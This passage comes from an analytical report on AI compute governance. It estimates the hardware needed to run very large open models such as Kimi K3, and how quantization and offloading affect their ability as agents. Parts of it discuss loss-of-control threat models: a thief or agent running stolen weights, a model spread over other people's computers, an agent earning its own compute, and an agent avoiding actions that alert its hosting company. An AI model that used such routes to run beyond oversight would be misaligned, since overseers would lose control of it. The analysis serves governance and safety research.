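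The argument does more to show that the strongest models depend on hardware than that they depend on large data centres. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but inference is easier to spread over many sites. Ord expects this to make data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls less effective.

Developers may also be able to train the results of long working back into a model's weights. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The system chose moves by searching through thousands of possibilities, and DeepMind trained its network to predict those choices without searching. After 40 days of repeating this, the system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, a professional standard, but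 the other 2,130 points required hardware to run the search at every move. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method will work for language models.

### Whether a lead protects anyone

The leaders' advantage reduces the danger only if someone uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most computing power could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and could detect attacks and disinformation automatically. Even if performance hit a ceiling and all models became equally good, these companies could run more copies, faster.

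Defending against misuse takes more than a better model. Developers first have to notice the dangerous capability, which they may miss in testing. Defensive software may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation might require monitoring their private messages. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that companies will build all these defences unless governments pay for or organise them. Defenders have from when the leading developers discover a capability until it reaches people who would misuse it, and that period ends immediately if a developer publishes the weights.

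Having more chips and stronger models than an attacker may not be enough to defend against some dangers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also cite a review of military scenarios in which the effect of extra investment varied widely and some technologies, such as missiles, probably favoured the attacker. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that how much falling costs weaken control over chips depends largely on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more.

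Using stronger models for defence is particularly difficult when the risk is loss of control, because defenders can't safely depend on the most advanced models if those models are hard to control. A developer might keep such a model switched off, but Pilz and colleagues point out that others would become able to build one as costs fell. Careful developers who put safety ahead of capability would also lose some of their lead. Because defence may not work, Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare in advance to restrict the development and spread of such capabilities.

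### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree over whether models that run on ordinary hardware will be good enough to cause serious harm, and whether anyone could afford to run enough of them. The answers depend on six points.

| Point | What would let dangerous capability spread | What would keep it in data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Sufficiently capable models fit in the memory that individuals and small groups can get | The models that matter keep outgrowing that memory |
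| Compression | Storing weights in fewer bits costs little ability | The loss is large on the tasks that matter |
| Lag | Models on one machine reach frontier abilities soon enough for those abilities still to be useful | By the time they catch up, defences have moved on |
| Cost | Hardware and the price of a finished task both fall quickly | Large models and long working stay expensive |
| Earnings | An agent can earn more than it spends on computing | It runs out of money without human support |
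| Scale | A few copies are enough to cause serious harm | Serious harm takes so many copies that the hardware is hard to gather or hide |

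## How much memory and hardware the largest open models need

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and bills it as the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take about 5,600 GB. The download is 1,561 GB because Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and released most of them in that form. Users therefore can't shrink it much further without going below 4 bits, where models may lose ability.

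AMD (2026) measured how the 1,561 GB divides up. The experts that the model chooses among for each token take 1,446 GB, or 93 per cent. The attention layers take 72 GB, two "shared" experts that every token uses take 24 GB, and everything else takes 18 GB. Each layer has 896 experts and uses only 16 per token, but a server has to keep them all available.

NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB of memory, so a node of eight has 2,304 GB and can hold the model with 743 GB to spare. The slightly older B200 has 192 GB, so a node of eight has 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little to hold the model.

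Copied weights and long texts quickly use up the spare 743 GB on the larger node. When eight GPUs share a model, each holds a slice of nearly every layer, plus a full copy of some smaller parts, because copying those is faster than dividing them. With these copies, AMD counts 1,640 GB of weights, or 205 GB on each of eight MI355X chips, which also have 288 GB of memory each. A text of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, adds about 15 GB per chip. That leaves room for only a handful of texts that long, plus the software's overhead. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, says that the model "can barely fit" in one of NVIDIA's eight-B300 servers.

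The weights contribute far more to this memory shortage than the KV cache does. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and the other 69 compress the earlier text into a fixed-size store. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 27 KB per token, roughly a fifth of what Mistral-7B needs, although Kimi K3 has nearly 400 times as many parameters.

### Why the published minimums differ

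Within days of the release, several companies published working setups that used 8 to 48 GPUs. The number varies mostly because some GPUs have more memory than others.

| GPU | Memory in eight of them | Smallest documented setup for one copy | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 or GB300 | 2,304 GB | 8 GPUs | vLLM |
| MI355X | 2,304 GB | 8 GPUs | AMD, vLLM |
| B200 or GB200 | 1,536 GB | 16 GPUs | vLLM, NVIDIA, Lambda |
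| H200 | 1,128 GB | 16 GPUs | vLLM |
| H100 | 640 GB | 32 GPUs | Hyperstack |

(The GB200 and GB300 are B200 and B300 chips paired with NVIDIA's own processor.)

The GPU counts jump from 8 to 16 to 32 because of how servers usually divide a model. In *tensor parallelism*, every GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the number of GPUs has to divide each layer's dimensions evenly. Kimi K3 has 96 attention heads and a width of 7,168, and only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 divide both, according to the cloud company Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Sixteen H100s have too little memory for the model and 20 can't split it evenly, so Hyperstack used 32.

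The main disagreement between the sources is over how many H200s the model needs. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of launch instructions, marks 16 in two nodes as verified, while NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 for a single copy. Both can be right, because the two setups leave different amounts of spare memory. The loaded weights took about 2,050 GB on Hyperstack's 32 H100s, and they should take less on 16 GPUs because splitting a model fewer ways duplicates fewer parts. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB, so that probably leaves only a few hundred gigabytes free. NVIDIA's setups need more spare memory because they are designed for agents, with texts of up to a million tokens and about 50 tokens a second for each user.

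NVIDIA's smallest listed GB300 setup also has 16 GPUs, but one of its 16-GPU setups runs two complete copies of the model on eight GPUs each. Its largest setup has 48 GB200s in three groups of 16. Two groups process prompts and the third generates answers. The cloud company Lambda fitted the model on 16 B200s by limiting texts to 49,152 tokens.

One copy of Kimi K3 needs one node of the newest GPUs, or two to four nodes of older ones. That is a small part of a data centre, and the user can rent it. Hyperstack's staff rented four H100 nodes the day after the release. They estimate that a customer following their steps would have a working copy in about 52 minutes, with more than half of that time spent downloading.

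### How fast Kimi K3 runs

A quick use of the speed rule would take 104 billion active parameters at 4 bits each and get 52 GB read per token. That is much too low. Only the 896 chosen-among experts are stored at 4 bits, and the parts that every token uses are mostly at 16. From AMD's breakdown, one token needs:

experts: 1,446 GB × 16 ÷ 896 ≈ 26 GB

everything else, leaving out the image-reading part and the vocabulary table: about 111 GB

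The total is about 137 GB. Parts that hold 2 per cent of the model's parameters account for four-fifths of the reading.

A B300 can read 8 TB of memory a second, so eight can read 64 TB. At 137 GB per token, that limits one user to 64,000 ÷ 137, or about 467 tokens a second. The mistaken figure of 52 GB would give 1,230. Hyperstack cites a vLLM measurement of 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s, which is 24 per cent of the limit. Chen got a similar 27 per cent from a single H100 running a small model.

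Copied weights explain part of the shortfall, because every GPU has to read its own copy. With AMD's arrangement, each chip would read about 27 GB per token, which lowers the ceiling to around 290 tokens a second. The GPUs probably spend much of the remaining time waiting. vLLM got 118 tokens a second from 16 GB300s, so doubling the hardware made the model only 6 per cent faster for a single user.

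A better way to speed up output for one user is *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each read of the weights can yield several tokens. On the same 16 GPUs, this raised vLLM's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and similar tasks, compared with 2.6 in creative writing.

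Batching helps Kimi K3, like other mixture-of-experts models, less than it would help a dense model. If 32 users each needed one token and the model picked experts at random, they would use about 44 per cent of the experts in each layer. The server would read about 745 GB, or 23 GB per token. That is a sixth of what it would read for a single user, whereas a dense model's reads per token would fall to nearly a thirty-second. Lambda served 32 requests at once on 16 B200s and got 298 tokens a second in total, or 9.3 per user. NVIDIA's more heavily tuned setup on 16 GB300s gave 24 users about 58 tokens a second each, and its setup on 32 H200s gave four users about 40 each.

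### Splitting the model across slower links

GPUs using tensor parallelism must stop to exchange results twice in each layer, after attention and after the experts. With 93 layers, that makes 186 exchanges per token. Inside a server, NVIDIA's dedicated links complete each exchange in a few millionths of a second. vLLM's instructions for tensor parallelism between servers require InfiniBand, a fast type of network found mainly in data centres and supercomputers.

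In Hyperstack's test, four nodes communicated over ordinary Ethernet, and Kimi K3 wrote 5.8 tokens a second for one user. Eight B300s have about as much total memory bandwidth as Hyperstack's 32 H100s but are about 19 times faster. The network isn't the only difference, since the H100 has to unpack 4-bit weights before using them and these were the slower, plug-in version of the card. But each token took 172 milliseconds, and a network delay of less than a millisecond per exchange would be enough to account for all of that time.

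The other common method, *pipeline parallelism*, gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. Each machine runs its block and passes the result to the next, so the number of exchanges depends on the number of machines. With a single user, however, only one machine works at a time.

A user on Hugging Face claims that the cheapest reasonable way to run Kimi K3 at home is to connect 16 DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA desktops with 128 GB of memory each. Together they have 2,048 GB, but the user reports no speed. Each Spark reads from memory at 273 GB a second. Before any network delay, the 16 could generate at most about 32 tokens a second if they all worked on every layer together, or 2 if they worked one after another.

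Home internet connections are far slower still. If volunteers, or someone controlling other people's computers, spread Kimi K3 over home machines with 32 GB gaming cards, the weights alone would fill 49 cards. If a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel between homes, which is reasonable within one region, the 186 exchanges in tensor parallelism would take at least 3.7 seconds per token. With pipeline parallelism, the 49 hand-offs would take about one second per token, while reading the weights would take less than a tenth of a second. Faster cards would barely help, because the network causes almost all of the delay.

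An agent also has to read text before it replies. In the typical agent step that NVIDIA built its benchmark around, the text is 64,000 tokens long, with 90 per cent already in the cache, and the reply is 400 tokens. The 6,400 new tokens have to pass through every machine, and each takes up at least 14 KB. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, that takes 37 seconds, and writing the reply takes another seven minutes. NVIDIA's target for the same step is about 13 seconds.

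Speculative decoding would avoid some of this delay by producing several tokens per trip around the chain. The machines could also work on other requests while one is in transit. Together, these methods could raise the group's total output well above one token a second. But each individual request would still be slow, and if one owner switched off a computer, the chain would stop working until another machine had loaded the missing layers. These problems are much less severe for smaller models, which need fewer machines, and don't arise for a model that fits on one card.

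### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

A single computer can also run a model too big for its GPU by keeping some of the weights in ordinary memory (RAM) or on disk. This is called offloading. RAM is much cheaper per gigabyte than GPU memory, but slower. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeToken*, give typical figures for a gaming PC:

| Where the weights are | Data read per second |
|---|---|
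| Memory on an RTX 5090 | 1,800 GB |
| RAM in a recent desktop | 80 to 90 GB |
| RAM, sent over the link to the GPU | about 60 GB |
| Solid-state drive | about 7 GB |

A dense model slows down roughly in line with these figures. A mixture-of-experts model slows down less, because the parts that every token uses can stay on the GPU while the experts, most of which are idle, are kept in RAM. When a token uses an expert in RAM, the computer can copy the expert to the GPU or run it on the CPU without moving its weights. Yang and colleagues' program, also called FreeToken, does both at once, in proportions that depend on the machine. It keeps recently used experts on the GPU because neighbouring tokens often use the same ones.

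On a desktop with an RTX 5090, FreeToken ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 22 to 25 tokens a second. Its expert weights take up about 140 GB, more than four times the card's memory. On a laptop with an 8 GB GPU, FreeToken ran the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 39 tokens a second. The largest model tested, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters, ran on a workstation with a single RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB. The results come from FreeToken's own developers, but the tests used real coding and tool-using agents, so they should carry over to agents better than most home benchmarks.

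Servers have more RAM than desktops and can read it faster. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a server with two processors and one or two RTX 5090s. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, ran at its original 8 bits and generated 21.5 tokens a second. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, reached 22.4. The models scored within about 1.2 percentage points of their official benchmark results, so the speed didn't come from making the models less capable. The paper passed peer review at a leading systems conference.

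Kimi K3 would be harder to run this way. It needs over 1.5 TB of RAM. Each token uses 137 GB of weights, and the 111 GB shared by all tokens won't fit on two gaming cards. Wang and colleagues' software read weights from RAM at up to 947 GB a second, so reading all 137 GB from RAM would limit the speed to about 7 tokens a second. Compressing the shared weights to 4 bits would shrink them to around 30 GB, small enough for two cards. Only the other 26 GB per token would then come from RAM, and the limit would rise to about 36 tokens a second. Wang and colleagues got less than half of the equivalent limit with DeepSeek-R1, so 10 to 20 tokens a second seems plausible for a well-built Kimi K3 server of this kind. The only reported attempt was slower. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* relays a user's claim of that speed with two RTX 5090s and 768 GB of RAM, after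 compressing the model to about 2 bits.

Offloading has two weaknesses that single-user speeds don't show. The first is that it reads long prompts slowly. Together, the tokens in a long prompt need almost every expert, so the computer has to send nearly the whole model to the GPU. This takes about two seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a fast desktop, and Kimi K3's 1,446 GB of experts would take 24 seconds over the same link. The delay can recur often for an agent, which adds new text to its prompt after almost every action.

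This kind of server also handles simultaneous requests poorly. When Wang and colleagues went from one request to two, total output rose by 56 per cent, but with six it was only 61 per cent above the single-request figure, or roughly 35 tokens a second for the whole machine. More requests need more experts, and the RAM was already close to its limit. The server can therefore support one agent or a few, while a GPU node running the same model can support dozens.

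### Older parts and solid-state drives

Hobbyists have used even cheaper hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks*, a Reddit user ran Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, on a workstation with a 12 GB RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021. The user kept the weights in 768 GB of second-hand Optane, a discontinued Intel memory two to three times slower than RAM, and reported about 4 tokens a second, or nearly three days for a million tokens.

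Strata, a hobby project that the electronics site Hackaday tried, works on a smaller scale. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model with 24,576 small experts, of which each token needs ten. The most-used experts stay on the graphics card, the rest normally in RAM, and a 29 GB lookup table on the drive. Its claimed speed on a 12 GB RTX 5070 is 50 to 90 tokens a second, depending on how far the user compresses the model. It needs at least 32 GB of RAM and about 80 GB of storage, which many gaming PCs already have. Hackaday's writer found the model useful for code but got wrong answers about who founded the site.

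A laptop can run a model far larger than its memory, though slowly, by reading the experts from its drive. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at about 5.5 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. Woods compressed the model to 120 GB, or 2.4 bits per parameter, and used fewer experts per token than the original does.

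WASTE, a program built on the same idea, has run all of Kimi K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro, according to its developers on Hugging Face. They recompressed the experts to 3 bits, but the file was still larger than a terabyte. For each token, the laptop read about 17 GB of experts from a drive that delivers 12.8 GB a second, and it generated one token every three seconds. At that speed, a million tokens would take about 35 days. With the file on an external USB drive, each token took 13 seconds.

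The WASTE result shows that no fixed amount of fast memory is strictly necessary, which weakens any claim that Kimi K3 can't run outside a data centre. But such a laptop would take 20 minutes to write the 400-token reply in NVIDIA's typical agent step. That might be fast enough for a person with one dangerous question, but not for an agent that has to react to events.

### Which models fit on which machines

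The table below combines these results with the earlier ones for smaller models. The sign ≈ marks sizes calculated with the memory rule, and speeds are for one user.

| Model | Weights as released | At about 4 bits | Smallest practical machine | Reported speed (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | same | One gaming card | 205 (RTX 5090) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.6 GB | 16.8 GB | One gaming card | 26 |
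| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | ≈70 GB | ≈18 GB | Laptop with an 8 GB GPU | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125B | ≈250 GB | ≈63 GB | Gaming PC with a 12 GB card | 50 to 90 (project's claim) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B | over 140 GB | same | Large-memory desktop with an RTX 5090 | 22 to 25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 807 GB | ≈199 GB | Large-memory desktop, or one node as released | 5.5 (laptop, 2.4 bits) |
| GLM-5.2, 753B | ≈1,506 GB | ≈377 GB | Large-memory workstation with a 96 GB card | Twice that of llama.cpp, a common rival program |
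| Kimi K2.5, 1T | ≈500 GB | same | Server or workstation with 768 GB of memory | 4 (user's claim, Optane) |
| Kimi K3, 2.8T | 1,561 GB | same | One node of eight 288 GB GPUs, or two to four older nodes | 111 (eight GB300s) |

A model serving a single agent now starts to need data-centre hardware somewhere between one and three trillion parameters. A computer with one good graphics card and enough RAM can run smaller models at 20 tokens a second or more, close to the median of 33 that Yang and colleagues report for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware for now, mainly because few machines elsewhere have 1.5 TB of memory of any kind.

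Size largely confines Kimi K3 to data centres when it has to run at full speed or in many copies. It is less of a barrier to running one slow copy, and it doesn't confine models of a few hundred billion parameters to data centres, although a few years ago each would have needed its own node.

### How large the closed models are

The hardware needed to run a stolen copy of a closed frontier model is much harder to determine, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their current flagship models. Outsiders can estimate these counts in three ways, all rough.

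One way to roughly estimate a closed model's parameter count is to test how many facts it recalls, since larger models recall more. On the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, scores rise 15 points for each tenfold increase in size, so an error of only 5 points would change the estimate by a factor of about two. Training on unusually fact-rich text would also make a model appear larger than it is.

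Speed is a less reliable guide to a model's size. If a company's model writes quickly on known hardware, the speed rule limits how many bytes it can be reading per token. But speculative decoding makes Kimi K3 run three times as fast on the same GPUs, so an outsider who didn't know about the draft model would think Kimi K3 was a third of its true size. This method also measures only the weights read for each token, and Kimi K3 stores eleven times as much as it reads.

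Hardware sets only a very loose upper limit on the size of closed models. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack with fast links and has about 20.7 TB of GPU memory. A closed model thirteen times the size of Kimi K3 could just fit in one rack, and a company could spread a larger model over several.

A closed model could just as well be smaller than Kimi K3, because smaller models cost less per token to serve. If the strongest closed models are about the size of Kimi K3, a thief would need at least one node of the newest GPUs to run one at normal speed. If they are several times larger, even a server full of RAM couldn't hold one, and the thief would need several linked nodes.

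## What compression costs in ability

Several of the home machines that ran very large models could do so only with weights compressed to 2 or 3 bits each. The speeds their owners reported don't show how well the compressed models work. If such heavy compression greatly reduces ability, these machines are running much weaker models than the models' names suggest.

### How quantization works

A weight released at 16 bits can take about 65,000 different values. Quantization replaces it with one of a much smaller set of evenly spaced values. The software divides the weights into groups, commonly of 128, and finds the largest and smallest weight in each. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the distance between neighbouring values, called the step size or scale, as

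step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

The software stores each weight only as the number of steps it lies above the smallest weight, rounded to a whole number. To use the weight, the chip multiplies that number by the step size and adds the smallest weight.

If a group of four weights runs from −0.62 to 0.88, its range is 1.5. The step between representable values is then 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 at 2 bits.

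| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 2 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| −0.31 | 3 | −0.32 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 0.24 | 9 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.88 | 15 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.88 |

Rounding can move a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.25 at 2 bits. Each bit removed more than doubles this maximum error.

One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of its whole group. If the last weight were 8.38 instead of 0.88, the 4-bit step would be 0.6, and the two middle weights would both round to −0.02. Smaller groups limit this loss of precision but take more space, because each group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight in a group of 128, and 4 bits per weight in a group of four.

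Better compression methods reduce the errors that most affect a model's output. GPTQ compresses one layer at a time and corrects for the errors it introduces. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales them to reduce their rounding error. Neither needs the developer's training data or equipment, so anyone who has downloaded a model can use them.

### Training with low precision in view

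A developer can also round the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. This usually gives better results than compressing a finished model, but it takes much more computation. Google did it for its Gemma 3 models. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, tested two of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.15 per cent at 16 bits and 67.07 per cent at 4 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 71.5 per cent at 16 bits and 70.64 per cent at 4 bits.

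Training matters more at lower precision. *Right On Q* (2026) tests a method called OnQ, which trains compressed models on self-generated reasoning, and compares it with other methods at 2 and 3 bits. At 2 bits, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with OnQ averaged higher on nine benchmarks than the 8-billion-parameter version did with any of the other methods, though the larger model needs about twice the memory. The gains were largest on competition mathematics and programming, where a model writes thousands of tokens and small errors add up.

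Compression shrinks a model less if its developer already releases it at about 4 bits per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 both have about a trillion parameters. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* gives the older model's size as 1.09 TB, or nearly 9 bits per parameter, and its smallest compressed version as 245 GB. Kimi K2.5 takes about 600 GB as released, and its smallest version is 240 GB. The compressed versions are about the same size, but compression reduces Kimi K2 by nearly 80 per cent and Kimi K2.5 by only 60 per cent, because Moonshot had already done most of the easy compression on K2.5 before release.

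Storing such a model at higher precision also helps little. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, the 8-bit file of the next model in the series is only 10 GB larger than the 4-bit one, presumably because most of the weights have no further detail to store.

### Losses on reasoning and long texts

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. Compression to 4 bits with the better methods lowered scores by around one percentage point. The average score of the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 48.7 to 47.4 with AWQ. At 3 bits it fell to 32.1 with AWQ and 38.1 with GPTQ. Scores fell more on harder tests, with losses on competition mathematics up to four times those on primary-school arithmetic.

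Larger models lose much less ability when compressed to 3 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) found that 3-bit AWQ cut the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lost an average of 4.0 per cent across five benchmarks. Compression is therefore more useful for making strong models widely available than tests on tiny models suggest.

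Lotfi and colleagues sorted the compressed model's 265 errors on MATH-500 and found that in 139 of them it had reached the correct solution, then questioned it and never gave it as the final answer. The uncompressed model did this 19 times. Compression changed the model's choice of words most where the uncompressed model's next word was already uncertain, and made the model more likely to write words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning.

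As a result, the average answer grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. By the speed rule, a 3-bit model can write at most a third faster than a 4-bit one, so answers more than four times as long make it far slower overall. GPTQ did less damage, but its answers were still 32 per cent longer, which cancels the gain in speed. Lotfi and colleagues recovered part of the loss, without using more memory, by making the model less likely to write 50 such words. This shortened its answers by 12 to 23 per cent on average, with accuracy about the same or better.

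Some losses appear only on long inputs, so short tests miss them. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, mostly on texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, with tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text and checking claims about whole novels. At 8 bits the models lost less than one point on average. At 4 bits they lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, the default in some popular software. Losses grew with the length of the text and were up to five times as large in languages other than English.

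Individual models vary widely around those averages. With BNB-nf4, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 per cent on one fact-finding test, while Qwen-2.5 72B, which is about the same size, improved slightly. Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones, but the differences show that a good result for one model at 4 bits is weak evidence about another. For agents, the long-text results are more relevant than the scores on short questions.

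### Why small losses may matter more to agents

An agent's task can take a hundred steps, and a mistake at any of them may ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, then

chance of finishing n steps = p^n

At 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If compression lowers reliability to 98 per cent, a drop that would barely show on a short test, the completion rate falls to 13 per cent.

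Real agents can often notice a failure and try again. The table shows how much this helps if the agent corrects a fixed share of its errors before they do harm.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps at 99% reliability | At 98% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 13% |
| Half | 61% | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 82% |

When its number of errors doubles, an agent that repairs its errors well loses 8 points instead of 24, and its relative loss is also far smaller. The damage from compression therefore depends heavily on whether it also weakens the agent's ability to recover, and on how many retries the task allows.

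In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits on τ²-bench, in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer. None of the final scores changed significantly. Gemma-4-31B, for example, solved 66.7 per cent of telephone-support tasks at 16 bits and 65.4 per cent at 4 bits.

When compressed to 4 bits, that model nonetheless made many more mistakes. The share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent. Nearly all of these tools were real ones that only the customer could use, such as the switch for aeroplane mode. The uncompressed model confused the same tools, but the 4-bit version did so about two and a half times as often. After at least one failed call, both versions recovered 55 per cent of the time.

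The score hardly moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an attempt. When Jang and colleagues recounted the results with lower limits, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points with ten failures allowed to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. They used existing logs and didn't rerun the agents under the lower limits, but the pattern is what one would expect if retries had kept errors from lowering the score.

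Qwen3.6-27B, the model that fits on a gaming card, had little of this weakness for compression to magnify. It called a missing tool less than 0.5 per cent of the time at either precision and showed no gap between the two under any limit. Better instructions removed most of the problem for Gemma. When the software responded to each failed call by listing the available tools and asking the agent to diagnose the error, the 4-bit model's rate of wrong calls fell from 38.3 to 2.9 per cent. Its score rose to 71.3, above that of the 16-bit model without this help.

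Retries also seem to have protected a small coding agent from the effects of compression. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 115 competition programming problems and let them run their code up to five times before submitting it. Across all three repeats of the test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 16 bits solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it. At 4 bits with AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. The total fell only from 27 to 25, but the compressed model depended entirely on testing its code.

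Compression did not cause a statistically significant drop in success rate for any of the four models Mehboob and colleagues tested. This is limited reassurance, because the problems were so hard that the models solved few of them even before compression. The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 13.9 per cent to 10.7 with AWQ and 11.0 with GPTQ. If the drop is real, the model lost more than a fifth of its successes with either method.

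The effect of compression on recovery is less settled than the matching 55 per cent figures suggest. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, made tools fail temporarily and compared 8-bit with 4-bit versions of two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result ranged from a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit version to a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit version, depending on the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt, stricter scoring of the same logs changed a 28-point advantage for the 8-bit version into a 15-point advantage for the 4-bit version. The experiment used only twenty tasks, so it is better evidence that such comparisons are sensitive to prompts and scoring than that either precision recovers better.

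For loss of control, much depends on which mistakes an agent can recover from. It can rerun a program that crashes, but it can't take back a payment to the wrong account or an action that has alerted the company renting it a server. The original calculation is more accurate for tasks with many steps that can't be undone.

### Three compressed models

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents on consumer hardware, in August 2026. Its model card, meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists two versions at "approximately 4-bit precision". The 19.7 GB version, for graphics cards with 32 GB of memory, scored 0.2 per cent worse than the original, and the 16.8 GB version, for 24 GB cards, scored 1.0 per cent worse. Without the separate part that reads images, the files average about 5.7 and 4.8 bits per parameter, so they are less compressed than true 4-bit versions would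 be.

Meta's figures are plausible, since they agree with what Liu and colleagues found for 4 bits. But Meta's figures are averages over 15 benchmarks that it doesn't name. A model that lost 15 per cent on one benchmark and nothing on the other fourteen would also have an average loss of 1 per cent. Meta says compression caused little or no loss on agent tasks, but gives no separate figures for them.

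Kimi K2.5 is a more extreme case. Unsloth cut the model from about 600 GB to 240 GB, at a nominal 1.8 bits per weight (*Kimi K2.5*). A user can expect around 10 tokens a second from this version with one 24 GB graphics card and about 256 GB of ordinary memory. The benchmark scores Unsloth provides alongside these figures are for the original model, so they don't show how well the compressed version performs. Unsloth recommends a 375 GB version as a better balance of size and quality.

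Unsloth's tests of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggest how much such compression can reduce ability. Given the same preceding text, a 1-bit version chose the same next token as the original about 77 per cent of the time. When both wrote 32 tokens on their own, the match was only about 8 per cent. A different token isn't necessarily a worse one, but Unsloth also saw loops, empty replies and tool calls that failed or never stopped. It advises against using these versions as agents and says they keep only general knowledge.

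If the 8 per cent counts texts in which all 32 tokens matched, it is far higher than the roughly 0.02 per cent (0.77^32) that independent errors would give. The disagreements must then be concentrated in some of the texts, and many may occur where the original model was also unsure, as Lotfi and colleagues found at 3 bits.

Other results from the same company, Unsloth, look much better. It reports that, with a newer compression method, a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the 125-billion-parameter model that hobbyists run on gaming PCs, scored 68.3 per cent on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. A 1-bit version of a DeepSeek model scored 69.5. Unsloth does not give the uncompressed scores for comparison, so the loss is unclear, but neither model can have lost most of its ability to use tools. Both are larger than the 27-billion-parameter model in the warning, which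 fits the pattern at 3 bits.

Bonsai 27B takes compression furthest. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes two compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. In the smaller version, every weight is −1 or +1, multiplied by a shared scale. The sign takes one bit and the scale adds an eighth of a bit, so each weight takes 1.125 bits and the file is 3.9 GB, small enough for a recent iPhone. The larger version also allows zero, which raises the total to 1.71 bits per weight (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for the three values, plus the scale) and the file size to 5.9 GB.

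The last column of the table divides the 1-bit version's failures by the original's, treating each score as a success rate.

| Type of test | Original | 1.71 bits | 1.125 bits | Increase in failures at 1.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
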